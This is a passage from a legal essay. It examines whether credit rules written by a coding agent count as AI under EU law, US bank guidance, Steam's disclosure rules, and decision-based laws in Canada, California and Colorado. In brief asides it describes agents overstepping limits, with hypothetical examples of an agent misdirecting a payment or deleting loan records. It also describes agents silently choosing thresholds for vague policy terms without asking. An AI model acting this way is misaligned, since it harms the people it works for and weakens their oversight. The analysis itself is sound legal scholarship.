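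Villalobos-Quesada raises a related doubt about rules that stopped changing before release. Her example is SPIDeRR, which estimates the probability of rheumatic disease from an online questionnaire. Researchers chose the questions, and logistic regression found the weights, which then stay fixed. Development involved inference, but in use the program does a calculation that a person could do by hand. She notes that one could argue that properties after release should weigh more, since the Act regulates products that reach the market or go into service. But she finds this argument hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that an element of the definition need not be present in both phases, and she leaves open whether SPIDeRR meets the definition.

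The hand calculation is a weak reason for an exemption, because a person with enough years could in principle work through a neural network's arithmetic too. SPIDeRR differs in that its calculation is short and its weights have a plain meaning. Those are good reasons to worry less about it, but they concern transparency, which isn't part of the Act's definition.

Origin could also be one factor among several. In a proposal to the Commission, presented at the European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025), Wendehorst and Nessler weigh three factors: how much data or specialist knowledge went into development, how much know-how the system creates while running, and how far its outputs are formally indeterminate. Version D would score high on the first factor and zero on the second. The third is harder to apply, because the file always gives the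 same answer to the same form, yet no formula settles who deserves a loan. The proposal softens the all-or-nothing result, but because its first factor counts specialist knowledge along with data, a long file written by experts could score as high as one derived by a machine. The proposal therefore loses part of the distinction that the origin view was meant to capture.

### When models write ordinary software

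The broader worry is that almost all software will soon be partly written by machines. If using a coding assistant were enough to lose the exclusion for rules written by humans, even a tax calculator could count as an AI system, since ordinary software already meets most of the definition's other elements.

The Commission's reassurance that most AI systems face no duties applies to the tax calculator, but not to software for lending or hiring. Developers also still have to work out whether their software is covered. Villalobos-Quesada reports that her research group has seen overly cautious readings of the definition, and she cites a Dutch organization that advises developers to "err on the side of caution". Those reactions concern simple statistical programs, without the added question of code written by a coding assistant.

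The origin view needs to be limited, as version B suggests, to cases where the model settled something about the decision that people had left open. Tax law fixes the rates and brackets, so a correct calculator contains no threshold that the model chose, and neither does the database query. A lending file derived from past defaults would still count as learned, as would one whose thresholds the model made up.

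This limit keeps most routine software out, but it adds paperwork. The finished code doesn't show which numbers a model added, so a developer relying on the limit would have to keep the specification, the prompts and the drafts, even for programs that turn out to be exempt.

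## The view that finished code is ordinary software, whoever wrote it

On another view, the status of a rule file depends only on the file itself. A fixed list of conditions that people can read and test would be ordinary software, whether an employee typed it or a coding agent derived it from past loans. The lender's agent in versions A, B and C would still count as AI because it runs a language model, but version D would be ordinary software throughout. An inspector would need to examine only the program, and developers wouldn't have to record which thresholds a model chose.

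*Metadata-Driven AI* comes close to this view by arguing that an error in model-written analysis code is an ordinary programming error. Nannini and colleagues place deterministic, rule-based automation outside the AI Act, which supports the view if it doesn't matter who wrote the rules. Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, made a related argument about labels in November 2025, when he wrote that an AI tag makes no sense for game stores because nearly all future production will involve AI (The Dispute Index, *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games*, 2026). If he is right, a label that depends on who wrote the code would apply to almost every program, and buyers would learn very little from it.

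### Reading, testing and repeating

The first argument for the view is that people can inspect, edit and test fixed code. In the mortgage tests by Toles and colleagues, models were flagging deposits because of the payer's name, and no written line showed it. If a coding agent had put such a condition into version D's rule file, an employee could find the line and delete it. The lender could also change one threshold, rerun last year's applications, and see exactly which decisions changed.

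Two banks that run identical code on the same applicants will refuse the same people. It seems odd to regulate one bank more heavily because a language model wrote its code.

These arguments rely on several properties that don't always go together:

| Program | Changes only when someone installs a new version | Same output for the same input | People can follow its logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hand-written thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
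| Version D | Yes | Yes | Yes, with effort |
| The Minesweeper program from AutoHarness | Yes | No, because some of its moves are random | Yes |
| A neural spam filter with frozen weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The spam filter is as fixed and repeatable as version D, and developers can test it on as many emails as they like. If those properties were enough, much of machine learning would be ordinary software. The view therefore depends mostly on readability, which is a matter of degree. An employee could read forty conditions in an afternoon. After two years of monthly rewriting, the file might contain 4,000, with exceptions to earlier exceptions. Each line would still be plain, but nobody could keep track of how the lines interact. A supporter of the view needs a limit somewhere between those sizes, and there is no obvious place to put it.

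Testing also works better for some rule files than for others. Forty independent true-or-false conditions have 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, which is too many to test one by one, but the lender can try values just above and below each threshold. Each test also needs a right answer to check the program's against. In version B, the written credit policy gives many of those answers. Version D has no such policy, and the lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Tests could confirm that version D refuses everyone whose debts exceed 37% of income, but they couldn't show whether 37% is a sensible limit.

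The argument about identical files is correct but assumes that someone already knows how well the file works. An inspector usually has one long file of unknown quality, so its origin is still a useful clue to what needs checking.

Version C is awkward for another reason, because its rule file stays finished for only a month. The lender could test the March file thoroughly and have a different one in April. On this view, each month's file might still count as ordinary software, but the lender would have to read and test every new file to have the same assurance.

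### The comparison with a compiler

Compilers have written machine instructions for decades, and nobody calls a tax calculator AI because a compiler produced its instructions. If being written by a machine were alone enough to make a program AI, nearly all software would be AI.

But a compiler has much less freedom than a language model. Suppose an employee writes this condition:

`if debt / income > 0.40: refuse`

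The compiler may choose where to store the two numbers, reorder some steps, and leave out calculations whose results are never needed. It can't change 0.40 to 0.35, because the compiled program must preserve the meaning that the programming language gives the condition.

A correct compiler preserves mistakes too, because it translates code exactly as written. In C, dividing one whole number by another discards the fraction. An applicant with debts of 18,000 euros and an income of 30,000 has a ratio of 0.6, but C's division returns 0, so the program doesn't refuse the application. It refuses only people whose debts are at least as large as their income. A coding model given the sentence "debts may not exceed 40% of income" would probably avoid this mistake, because it works from what the sentence is likely to mean.

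That ability is useful, and it is also why the comparison with a compiler fails. A coding model that turns the policy's phrase "stable employment" into code has to choose a number of months, whereas a compiler would stop with an error message if given an instruction this vague.

The experiments with written policies are consistent with this difference. Handschuh and colleagues used a precisely worded sentence about receipts, and it became a working rule every time, much as it would if a compiler had translated it. Voboril's prototype missed a few rules of a whole lending policy in some runs, which would be unacceptable in a compiler.

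Version B is better compared to the work of an outside programmer. If the lender hired one to code its policy, that person would also have to decide what "stable employment" means, and the result would still be ordinary software. Filling gaps is therefore not enough to make a program AI. Recital 12 of the AI Act does distinguish between the two authors, since it exempts rules defined solely by natural persons. But a supporter of the finished-code view can reply that this distinction comes from the recital's wording, not from any difference in the risk to applicants.

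Neither comparison fits version D well. Its coding agent received loan records but no policy, so it had no specified meaning to preserve and no gaps in instructions to fill. The process resembles training, where a program also searches past cases for a pattern and then holds the result fixed. A human analyst could do the same search by hand, as Poretschkin and Naeven did for their manual scorecard. The finished-code view does handle that pair of scorecards more neatly than the origin view, because it gives the same legal status to two cards with nearly the same points and accuracy.

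### Two exclusions in US bank supervision

US bank supervisors partly follow this view. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" based on statistical, economic or financial theory that turns data into "quantitative estimates".

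"Model" here is a broader term than "language model" and includes a formula that estimates the chance of default. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, and also "deterministic rule-based processes and software" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind "their design or use". In a footnote, they also exclude generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

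Suppose the lender were a US bank with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, the size for which the agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant. Its systems would probably have this status:

| Part | Covered by the guidance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in versions A, B and C | No | It is generative and agentic AI |
| Rules written by staff (A) or translated from their policy (B) | Probably not | They are deterministic, and usually no formal theory lies behind them |
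| Rules derived from past loans (C and D) | Disputed | They are deterministic, but statistics may lie behind their design |
| A scorecard built with logistic regression | Yes | It uses a statistical method to estimate risk |

In version C, both the agent and the rules it writes could therefore fall outside the guidance. The agencies excluded agents because the technology is new and changing, and they excluded deterministic programs with no theory behind them because they don't consider those to be models. A file of model-written rules looks like the simple software that banks have always run, but its contents come from the technology that the agencies considered too new to cover.

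Whether the agencies would exempt version D depends partly on how their text is parsed. The condition about theories follows the words "processes and software" and could limit both nouns or only the second. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists deterministic rule-based processes as one exclusion and software without underlying theories as another. On that reading, version D is exempt because it follows fixed rules. If the condition limits both nouns, which seems the more natural reading, the bank also has to ask whether theories underlie its design.

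Because the guidance refers to "design", it covers how the code was designed as well as the finished code. If version D's coding agent had tested its conditions statistically, as *SR-Fraud* does with its escalation rules, statistical theory would underpin the file's design, and the exclusion would not apply. If the agent had guessed plausible thresholds, there might be no theory behind them, so the careless file would be easier to exclude than the careful one. The agencies are unlikely to have intended this, but it follows from a definition based on theories rather than on unchecked decisions.

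The bank could also argue that Version D falls outside the definition, because it accepts or refuses applications and a refusal is not obviously a "quantitative estimate". A scorecard that gives an applicant 540 points fits the definition more easily than a list of conditions that refuses the same applicant.

The EU classifies software differently. The US guidance typically covers a scorecard based on logistic regression, while the Commission's guidelines may exclude it from the AI Act. The Commission counts an expert system with hundreds of hand-written medical rules as AI, but the US guidance could exempt similar software at a bank if it wasn't based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

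### What still applies to an excluded program

The agencies still expect banks to manage the risks of tools that fall under either exclusion. In the footnote that excludes agents, they write that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tools the guidance doesn't cover. In another footnote, they keep their power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

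Falling outside the definition also removes less protection than it might seem, because the guidance isn't binding. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, says banks will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. In practice, the definition affects which systems banks list as models and what checks they run on them. Orrick expects the narrower definition to let banks remove simple rule-based systems from those lists. For listed models, the agencies describe examining whether the design makes sense, comparing outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring the model as conditions change. They also recommend "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. A bank that classed Version D as simple software might skip all of these checks, even though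 Version D would benefit from them.

Bankers disagree about how much the gap matters. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, accepts that the old guidance fitted language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It notes that the American Bankers Association welcomed the change as making room for innovation. The piece predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents, and it urges banks to keep an inventory of every AI tool in use. Such an inventory would include the lender's coding agent but might well leave out a rule file the agent wrote last year, since the file is not an AI tool on the finished-code view.

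American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left out generative AI because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that existing expectations still apply. Some evidence supports this. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. The OCC's bulletin also announced that the agencies planned to request information from banks about their use of AI, including AI agents. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that state attorneys general wanted more than this and were asking Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

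On November 4, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI, which the US government now officially calls "super intelligence". The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, and suggests classifying risk by consequences, how much authority a system has, and human oversight, instead of by technical sophistication. For example, a "simple rules-based agent" with permission to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The example suggests that even simple rules can need close supervision, but it doesn't bring rule-based software back under the April guidance.

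Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that the framework creates no enforceable standards either, and that the factors a bank may consider include explainability and provenance. Version D would do well on explainability because its conditions are readable. If provenance includes how a bank obtained its rules, Version D's provenance would be a reason to look more closely.

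The OCC also says that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. Nobody would call the document an AI system. A computer can directly execute a rule file that a model drafted, which it can't do with a document, but the OCC's practice shows how natural it is to judge a finished text without much regard for who drafted it.

### Steam's disclosure form

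Some companies have had to decide whether AI-written code needs a label. Valve runs Steam, the biggest store for PC games, and since January 2024 it has required developers to describe how they use AI. Much of each description appears on the game's store page. The original rule clearly covered code. Valve's developer documentation, *Content Survey*, listed "art/code/sound/etc" as examples of what developers had to describe if they made it with AI tools before release.

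In January 2026 Valve changed Steam's AI disclosure form. GamesRadar+'s *Valve softens Steam AI disclosure* reports that the form now focuses on AI's role in creating "content that is shipped with your game, and is consumed by players", rather than on "efficiency gains" from AI tools.

Most press reports concluded that developers no longer have to disclose coding assistants. That is a reasonable inference, but the quoted words don't mention code. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* writes that the exemption "presumably" includes coding helpers, and PCGamesN's *Steam's new gen-AI declaration form focuses on what you actually see* writes that developers can "seemingly" use efficiency tools without disclosure. Simon Carless of the newsletter GameDiscoverCo, who spotted the change, was more confident that code helpers don't need to be disclosed. Valve's documentation still listed "code"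 as an example in March, but by November, according to The Dispute Index, it listed artwork, sound, narrative and localization instead. This is fairly good evidence that Valve no longer wants to know about code, although removing code from the examples doesn't explicitly exempt it.

Model-written code is certainly "shipped" with a game, but it is less clear whether players "consume" it. Suppose a studio has a model write the program that controls a computer opponent, much as AutoHarness produced programs that play puzzles. A player would spend hours facing rules that a model wrote. The studio would have had to disclose this under the old wording, but under the new wording it could argue that players consume the pictures, sounds and story, not the program. Avoiding disclosure would be harder if a language model controlled the opponent during play, because Valve separately asks about content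 that AI generates while the game is running and about the safeguards on it.

Valve's form thus comes close to the finished-code view, at least for code that players don't notice. But Valve uses the answers to check games for illegal or infringing content and to tell customers what they are buying, not to define AI or judge whether a program makes good decisions. Few customers choose a game based on who wrote its code for saving files, and a wrong move by a computer opponent does little harm. These reasons don't apply to the lender, because an applicant has a much stronger interest in where a refusal came from.

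Many people in the games industry disagree with the exemption. PC Gamer's *Major industry survey* reports on a GamesIndustry.biz poll of games workers. In the poll, 48.7% disagreed and 32.1% agreed with requiring disclosure only for content that players consume and not for efficiency tools, while 88.4% wanted Valve to make developers declare any use of generative AI.

Many developers do disclose AI help with programming. We Love It's *AI Disclosures*, a page that tracks Steam games, lists 2,556 released games that mention it, or 13.9% of released games with an AI disclosure. The category also includes debugging and development tools, and some developers may have been following the old wording. Still, quite a few developers treated model-written code as something customers might want to know about.

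### A coding tool that is an AI system

Companies that sell coding models have to classify the tool itself. Mistral AI's *Vibe Code* describes the French company's coding product as "a specialized AI system" and adds that it is not a high-risk one. This is easy to accept, since the product runs a language model and people can use it to write almost anything.

Mistral's classification covers the tool, not the programs that customers write with it. If a lender used Vibe Code to derive version D from loan records, the finished-code view would treat the coding tool as an AI system without high-risk duties and the rule file as ordinary software without any duties under the Act. Because the lender installed only the tool's output, nobody would have the Act's high-risk duties for the rules that decide on loans, even though an AI system found those rules.

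Mistral also planned to mark the output of Vibe Code as AI-generated by December 2, 2026, in line with the AI Act's transparency duties. A mark doesn't turn code into an AI system, just as it doesn't turn a generated picture into one. But it could help an inspector trace where a rule came from, and so reduce the heavy record-keeping that the origin view requires. How much it helps would depend on whether the mark remains after a programmer edits the code or copies a function into another file.

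### The conflict over the building phase

The finished-code view fits poorly with the Commission's reading of the AI Act, which takes the building phase into account. A test of only the finished program leaves out the phase in which a coding agent would have derived version D.

The two approaches still agree on many systems. A neural spam filter that no longer learns is AI under both, for the Commission because of how developers built it and on the finished-code view because its weights are unreadable. They disagree about readable logic, including some that people wrote by hand. The Commission counts both inductive logic programming and hand-written expert systems as AI techniques, but on the finished-code view the fixed, readable rules of either would be ordinary software.

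Supporters have a partial answer in the Commission's exclusions. If a forecast based on last week's average temperature can be excluded because the finished product is simple, supporters can ask why forty readable conditions shouldn't be excluded too. But those exclusions are among the most criticized parts of the guidelines, and, unlike the weather forecast, the forty conditions can lead to someone being refused a loan.

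The US wording is not much more helpful to people who hold this view. The banking agencies ask about theories rather than inference, but their phrase "design or use" also covers how a program was made. A bank that wanted to exclude version D based on the finished code alone would have to explain why the statistics used to build it aren't part of its design.

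## The view that the law should look at the decision, not the technique

A loan refusal affects the applicant in the same way whether an employee wrote the rule behind it or a coding agent derived the rule from past loans. Some scholars and lawmakers conclude that legal duties should depend on what a program decides and whom the decision affects, not on how the program was built. The lender would then owe applicants the same notices and explanations whichever of the four versions of its agent it used, and nobody would have to work out whether version D can infer.

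Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* quotes a supporter of a Colorado law of this kind, who said that people denied housing or a job by automated technology "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". This presumably applies equally when an employee picked the criteria.

### Schuett's case against defining AI

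Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argued that lawmakers shouldn't use the term "AI" to set the scope of a law. He later updated the paper to discuss the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. He begins with six requirements for a legal definition: it must not cover cases that need no regulation or miss cases that do, and it must be precise, understandable, practical to apply and flexible enough to survive technical change. He thinks existing definitions of AI clearly meet only the last requirement. For example, they cover game-playing programs that need no regulation, and some replace the vague word "intelligence" with the equally vague "goal".

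Courts deal with vague words all the time, so one could leave the problem to them. Schuett answers that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "AI" is an extreme case. Judges would also have to develop a definition that meets the same six requirements, so the problem would only change hands. The muddle over chess programs and expert systems in the Commission's guidelines suggests that he had a point. Joshua Ellul put the alternative in the title of a 2022 article, *Should we regulate Artificial Intelligence or some uses of software?*

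Schuett would start from the risks a law is meant to reduce, and define the law's scope by some combination of technical approach, application and capability. He thinks none of the three is enough alone, because each would miss some risky systems. His example is a regulation for facial recognition in law enforcement "based on supervised learning", or learning from labeled examples.

So Schuett supports only part of the view, since he keeps technique as one of the elements. A law covering "credit decisions based on supervised learning" would exclude version A's hand-written rules and restart the argument about version D. Version D would probably be covered, because past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted" are labeled examples, but the lender could still reply that only the coding agent did any learning. A law has to drop technique from its scope to avoid that argument.

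### Four sets of rules about decisions

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even when a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The article applies whether or not the software learned its behavior. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

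The Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that amended the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the present article as a prohibition with limited exceptions and reports that the proposal would abandon this structure. A draft compromise among the member states appears to have removed the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The old wording of Article 22 therefore still applies.

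The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to federal departments, defines an automated decision system as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's June 2025 *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes everything from "deterministic rules-based systems to advanced AI systems". It also covers criteria that people developed using their judgment, criteria that a system developed on its own, and mixtures of the two. It addresses model-written rules much more directly than the AI Act or the Commission's guidelines do.

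California's regulations apply to "automated decisionmaking technology" (ADMT). The final definition, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), covers any technology that handles personal information and computes an output that replaces, or "substantially" replaces, a human decision. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*, a page by the state's privacy agency, the CPPA. The duties on automated decisions start on January 1, 2027.

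When the CPPA removed the term "AI" from its draft, one commenter worried that companies would claim their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The agency replied that the rules cover any technology that replaces human decisions, including AI.

Colorado made the same change on a larger scale. Its 2024 AI Act never took effect, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which also defines its scope through ADMT. The new law covers technology whose output is used to "materially influence" an important decision about a person, and its duties also begin on January 1, 2027.

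| Rules | Decisions covered | If a human takes part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | The article stops applying, if the human really decides |
| Canada's directive | Federal administrative decisions about a client | The directive still applies |
| California's regulations | Providing or denying loans, housing, education, jobs or health care | The ADMT rules stop applying, if the human passes a three-part test |
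| Colorado's law | Similar fields, plus insurance and public benefits | The law still applies if the output materially influences the decision |

### Spreadsheets and calculators

A law that covers any computation needs a limit, or it would cover pocket calculators. In an earlier draft, the CPPA exempted calculators, databases and spreadsheets only if they did not replace or substantially facilitate a human decision. It gave the example of a company using spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to dismiss, and said this use would count as ADMT. The final text has no such example, but the National Law Review reports that a spreadsheet can still be ADMT if it replaces human decision-making.

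Canada exempts systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria from a law, such as a minimum age of 18. Colorado exempts calculators, but it exempts spreadsheets only if they don't use machine learning or language models and a person has to analyze the results.

Colorado's exemption therefore makes technique matter again. Suppose a language model writes the formulas in a loan officer's spreadsheet, and the officer analyzes the results. The finished spreadsheet runs no language model, but its author arguably used one. This is the version D problem again, but it matters less here because a spreadsheet that loses the exemption triggers the law's duties only if it materially influences an important decision.

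### The lender's four versions

The four versions have the same status under all four sets of rules if no employee looks at individual applications, the lender is large enough for California's rules to apply, and, in Canada, a federal department runs the same agent for a public loan program. People wrote every threshold in version A, but that doesn't count as human involvement because none of them took part in the decision about a particular applicant. The lender also can't avoid the rules by switching off its language model, because version D refuses the same people without any employee's involvement.

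Under this view, the law would also cover a logistic regression credit score that automatically refuses applicants, so no one would need to decide what the Commission meant by its paragraph on regression.

Whether the law applies now depends on what the system is used for. Colorado's law would cover version C's monthly lending rules but not the weekly rule updates in *SR-Fraud*, because it excludes fraud prevention. It also excludes routine processes, including the "communication of decisions", so a language model that only turns a refusal into a polite letter would probably be exempt. No one would have to decide whether the letter writer and the credit rules form one system.

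Some differences between the versions still matter. In Canada, if a statute caps debts at 40% of income, a program that only checks this cap is exempt, whoever wrote it. A program that turns "stable employment" into 12 months with the same employer is covered because it replaces someone's judgment. The origin view needed a similar limit for version B, but under that view it would matter whether an employee or a model chose the 12 months, which it wouldn't in Canada.

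Version C also needs more record-keeping. Colorado requires companies to keep the records needed to show compliance, which may include version numbers and change logs, for at least three years after a decision. With a new rule file every month, the lender could have 36 files in its archive at a time. Without that archive, an applicant refused in March could never find out which conditions were in force.

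Lenders may still fall outside California's rules for reasons unrelated to technique. The state's privacy law exempts personal information that falls under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, so the rules probably do not apply to many loan applications.

### How much a human decides

If the lender has an employee make the final decision, Article 22 and California's rules may no longer cover its rule file, even if the file is unchanged. This is partly intended, since a careful employee can catch a misread payslip. But regulators then have to distinguish a careful employee from one who clicks "approve" without checking.

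California's test requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, to analyze it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. The CPPA's November 2024 draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, and one comment objected that this went beyond the European idea of a decision based solely on automated processing. After broad criticism, the agency narrowed the definition. California's rules now exclude an agent that only makes recommendations to a qualified loan officer, while Colorado's cover it.

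Agents make the test harder to apply because they can ask for approval at many points. Suppose an employee approves six steps in each loan application: the applicant's identity, the income figure, the credit report, the debt ratio, the risk rating and the final letter. With 200 applications in an eight-hour day, the employee has 2.4 minutes for each, or 24 seconds per step. That is enough to compare an income figure with a payslip, so the employee might pass California's test for that step. But nobody has considered whether the applicant should get a loan. The regulation refers to reviewing information relevant "to make or change the decision", which suggests that the review has to cover the whole decision.

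One small approval can also settle the outcome. If the employee accepts an income of 2,300 euros when the payslip shows 3,200, a fixed rule may refuse the application three steps later. The employee has then caused the refusal without deciding to refuse. When an agent chooses its own steps, the lender can't say in advance when an employee will be involved or what the agent will show them.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a simpler version of this problem in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, about a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so adding a human at the end doesn't automatically remove the decision from Article 22. But "strongly" is a matter of degree, and with six approvals it is hard to say how much of the result came from the agent.

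Canada tried to distinguish systems that recommend from systems that decide, but in a review of the directive, the government found the distinction unclear and wrote that it had caused confusion about which systems were covered. The current guide includes systems that give an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, even if the officer makes the final decision. The directive instead treats human involvement as a requirement for riskier systems. In the 2023 version, a human must make the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels.

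This is the better arrangement for agents, because adding approvals can't take a system out of scope. Colorado's law works similarly, since the output only has to be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. Its weakness is that it excludes tools that summarize information for human review without producing a score, recommendation or other inference that influences the result. A summary without a score can still influence the result a great deal, for example by leaving out an applicant's explanation for a missed payment.

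### Too much ordinary software

The drawback of ignoring technique is that these rules also cover programs few people would call AI. The Canadian guide, for example, includes software that shows an officer matched information from several databases. A lender with 4,000 hand-written credit rules would be covered from the start, whereas the AI Act might not cover it until it connects a language model. Schuett's warning about overly broad definitions also applies here, since EU law must not regulate more than its purpose requires.

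The reply is convincing for lending. A lender using four thousand hand-written rules can refuse many people, and a company can fulfill the main duties without knowing how its software was developed. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes these duties as notice that automation is in use, an explanation afterwards, and some way to opt out, appeal or correct the data, depending on the state. Colorado even lets creditors use a notice they already send under federal credit law, if it also meets the state's requirements. The reply is weaker for software that merely helps an official find a file, where a full impact assessment may be more work than the program justifies.

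### Agents that decide nothing about a person

An agent can do serious damage without making a decision about anyone. Suppose the lender's agent sends 20,000 euros to the wrong account, or deletes a month of loan records while tidying a database. Neither action determines whether a person gets a loan, so decision-based rules would mostly not apply. They also don't cover most agents that write software.

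Schuett's framework can cover these cases because it includes capabilities. He compares a virtual assistant that reminds its user of birthdays with one that can buy products, and points out that the second ability brings very different risks. For more advanced systems, he suggests covering "recursive self-improvement", defined as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". That definition looks rather broad today. It seems to cover Xu's experiment, in which GPT-5.6 Sol improved its own scaffold, a 430-line program for running commands, though Schuett probably did not have such a program in mind.

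Supporters can also reply that decision-based rules don't have to cover every harm, since product liability and security law can deal with lost money and deleted records. This is fair, but it means giving up the idea that regulation in general could be based on the decision instead of on whether a system is AI. A government would still need to define which agents its other rules cover.

### Duties that need training data

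Some duties make sense only for parts that learned. Colorado requires developers to describe the categories of data "used to train the covered ADMT, to the extent known". For version A's hand-written rules, there is nothing to describe. For version D, the honest answer would be the past loans, but a vendor that sold the rule file could say that nobody trained it. (The lender itself wouldn't have this duty if it built the system only for internal use, because Colorado doesn't then count it as a developer.)

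The simplest reply is to decide whether the law applies by looking at the decision, and to vary a few of the duties by technique. The AI Act already does something similar among the systems it covers, since those without trained models have to meet the data quality criteria only for their testing data. Canada's directive avoids most of the difficulty by requiring departments to test both the data a system uses and its underlying model for unintended bias, which they can do whether the system uses a hand-written rule or a neural network.

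Lawmakers would still have to say what counts as training when a coding agent writes rules from past cases, but a mistake would do less harm. If a regulator wrongly concluded that nobody had trained version D, applicants would lose one disclosure. The same mistake in applying the AI Act's definition would remove all of the high-risk duties.

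## Whether human review turns a model's rule into a human one

Who wrote a rule need not matter under laws about decisions, but it may matter under the AI Act, because recital 12 excludes systems whose rules were "defined solely by natural persons". Suppose an employee at the lender signs off on a rule file that a coding agent derived from past loans. If the signature makes the employee the author, the lender could switch off its language model and run version D outside the Act. In versions B and C, the signature could change only the status of the rule file, since a language model still runs. The signature is irrelevant on the finished-code view, but on the origin view a lot depends on what the employee did before signing.

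### Specifying, understanding, testing and approving

An employee can be involved with a rule in four ways:

| Act | Example at the lender | What a person may never have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Before any code exists, the employee writes that applicants need 12 months with the same employer | Nothing about that condition |
| Understanding | The employee can explain what the condition does and whom it refuses | Why it is 12 months and not 9 |
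| Testing | The employee runs sample applications and checks the results | Anything the samples don't cover |
| Approving | The employee signs the file | Possibly everything |

"Defined" most plainly means "specified". Poretschkin and Naeven read the Act this way when they contrast systems that data helped to shape with those "fully specified ex ante by human developers". "Ex ante" means beforehand, so an employee who reads a finished file has not specified its rules in this sense. The Commission's exemption for basic data processing also excludes systems that use learning at any stage, and an employee's approval doesn't change what the coding agent did in the building phase.

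Understanding seems too weak by itself. A tenant can understand every clause of a lease without having written any of it.

Testing a rule is close to specifying it if the employee decides on the right answers before running the code. Deciding that an applicant with 11 months in a job should fail and one with 12 should pass sets the threshold at 12 months, just as a written instruction would. Cases that are further apart leave more of the choice to the model. If the employee decides only that 6 months should fail and 24 should pass, any whole number from 7 to 24 satisfies both cases, and the model has picked one of 18 possible thresholds.

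Approving a model's rule can make people responsible for it without making them its authors. The best argument that approval makes the rule human is that ministers sign regulations drafted by officials, and the regulations count as the ministers' own. The lender's credit committee could adopt the coding agent's file in the same way, and would then be responsible for it. But a committee can also approve a neural network, and nobody would conclude that this turned its learned weights into rules defined by people.

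A defender of approval could limit the claim to rules the approver can read and has thought about. Suppose the employee in version B sees "at least 12 months", checks how many applicants would fail at 6 or at 24, and keeps 12 for a reason. This is hard to distinguish from a manager accepting a colleague's suggestion. The word "solely" still counts against the claim, but a court could reasonably find that the employee made the choice. The argument is much weaker for version C, where the only reason for a threshold is usually that the coding agent found it fitted past loans. In Poretschkin and Naeven's scheme, a scorecard stays at the same level even when an expert merges some of an algorithm's bins.

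If approval can count only when the reviewer has really thought about the rule, it matters how much thought reviewers usually give. Almost all the evidence on this comes from ordinary software.

### How much model-written code people read

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). That share doesn't measure how many decisions AI makes, since a model can write a thousand lines to carry out a one-sentence instruction from an engineer. More tellingly, Anthropic also reported that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition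 doesn't require the person to understand the result.

*SWE-chat* (2026) collects logs from real coding sessions. In 41% of cases, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that users committed (saved to the project). Agents like Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. An agent given a phrase like "stable employment" will therefore probably pick a number to define it without asking, unless told to ask.

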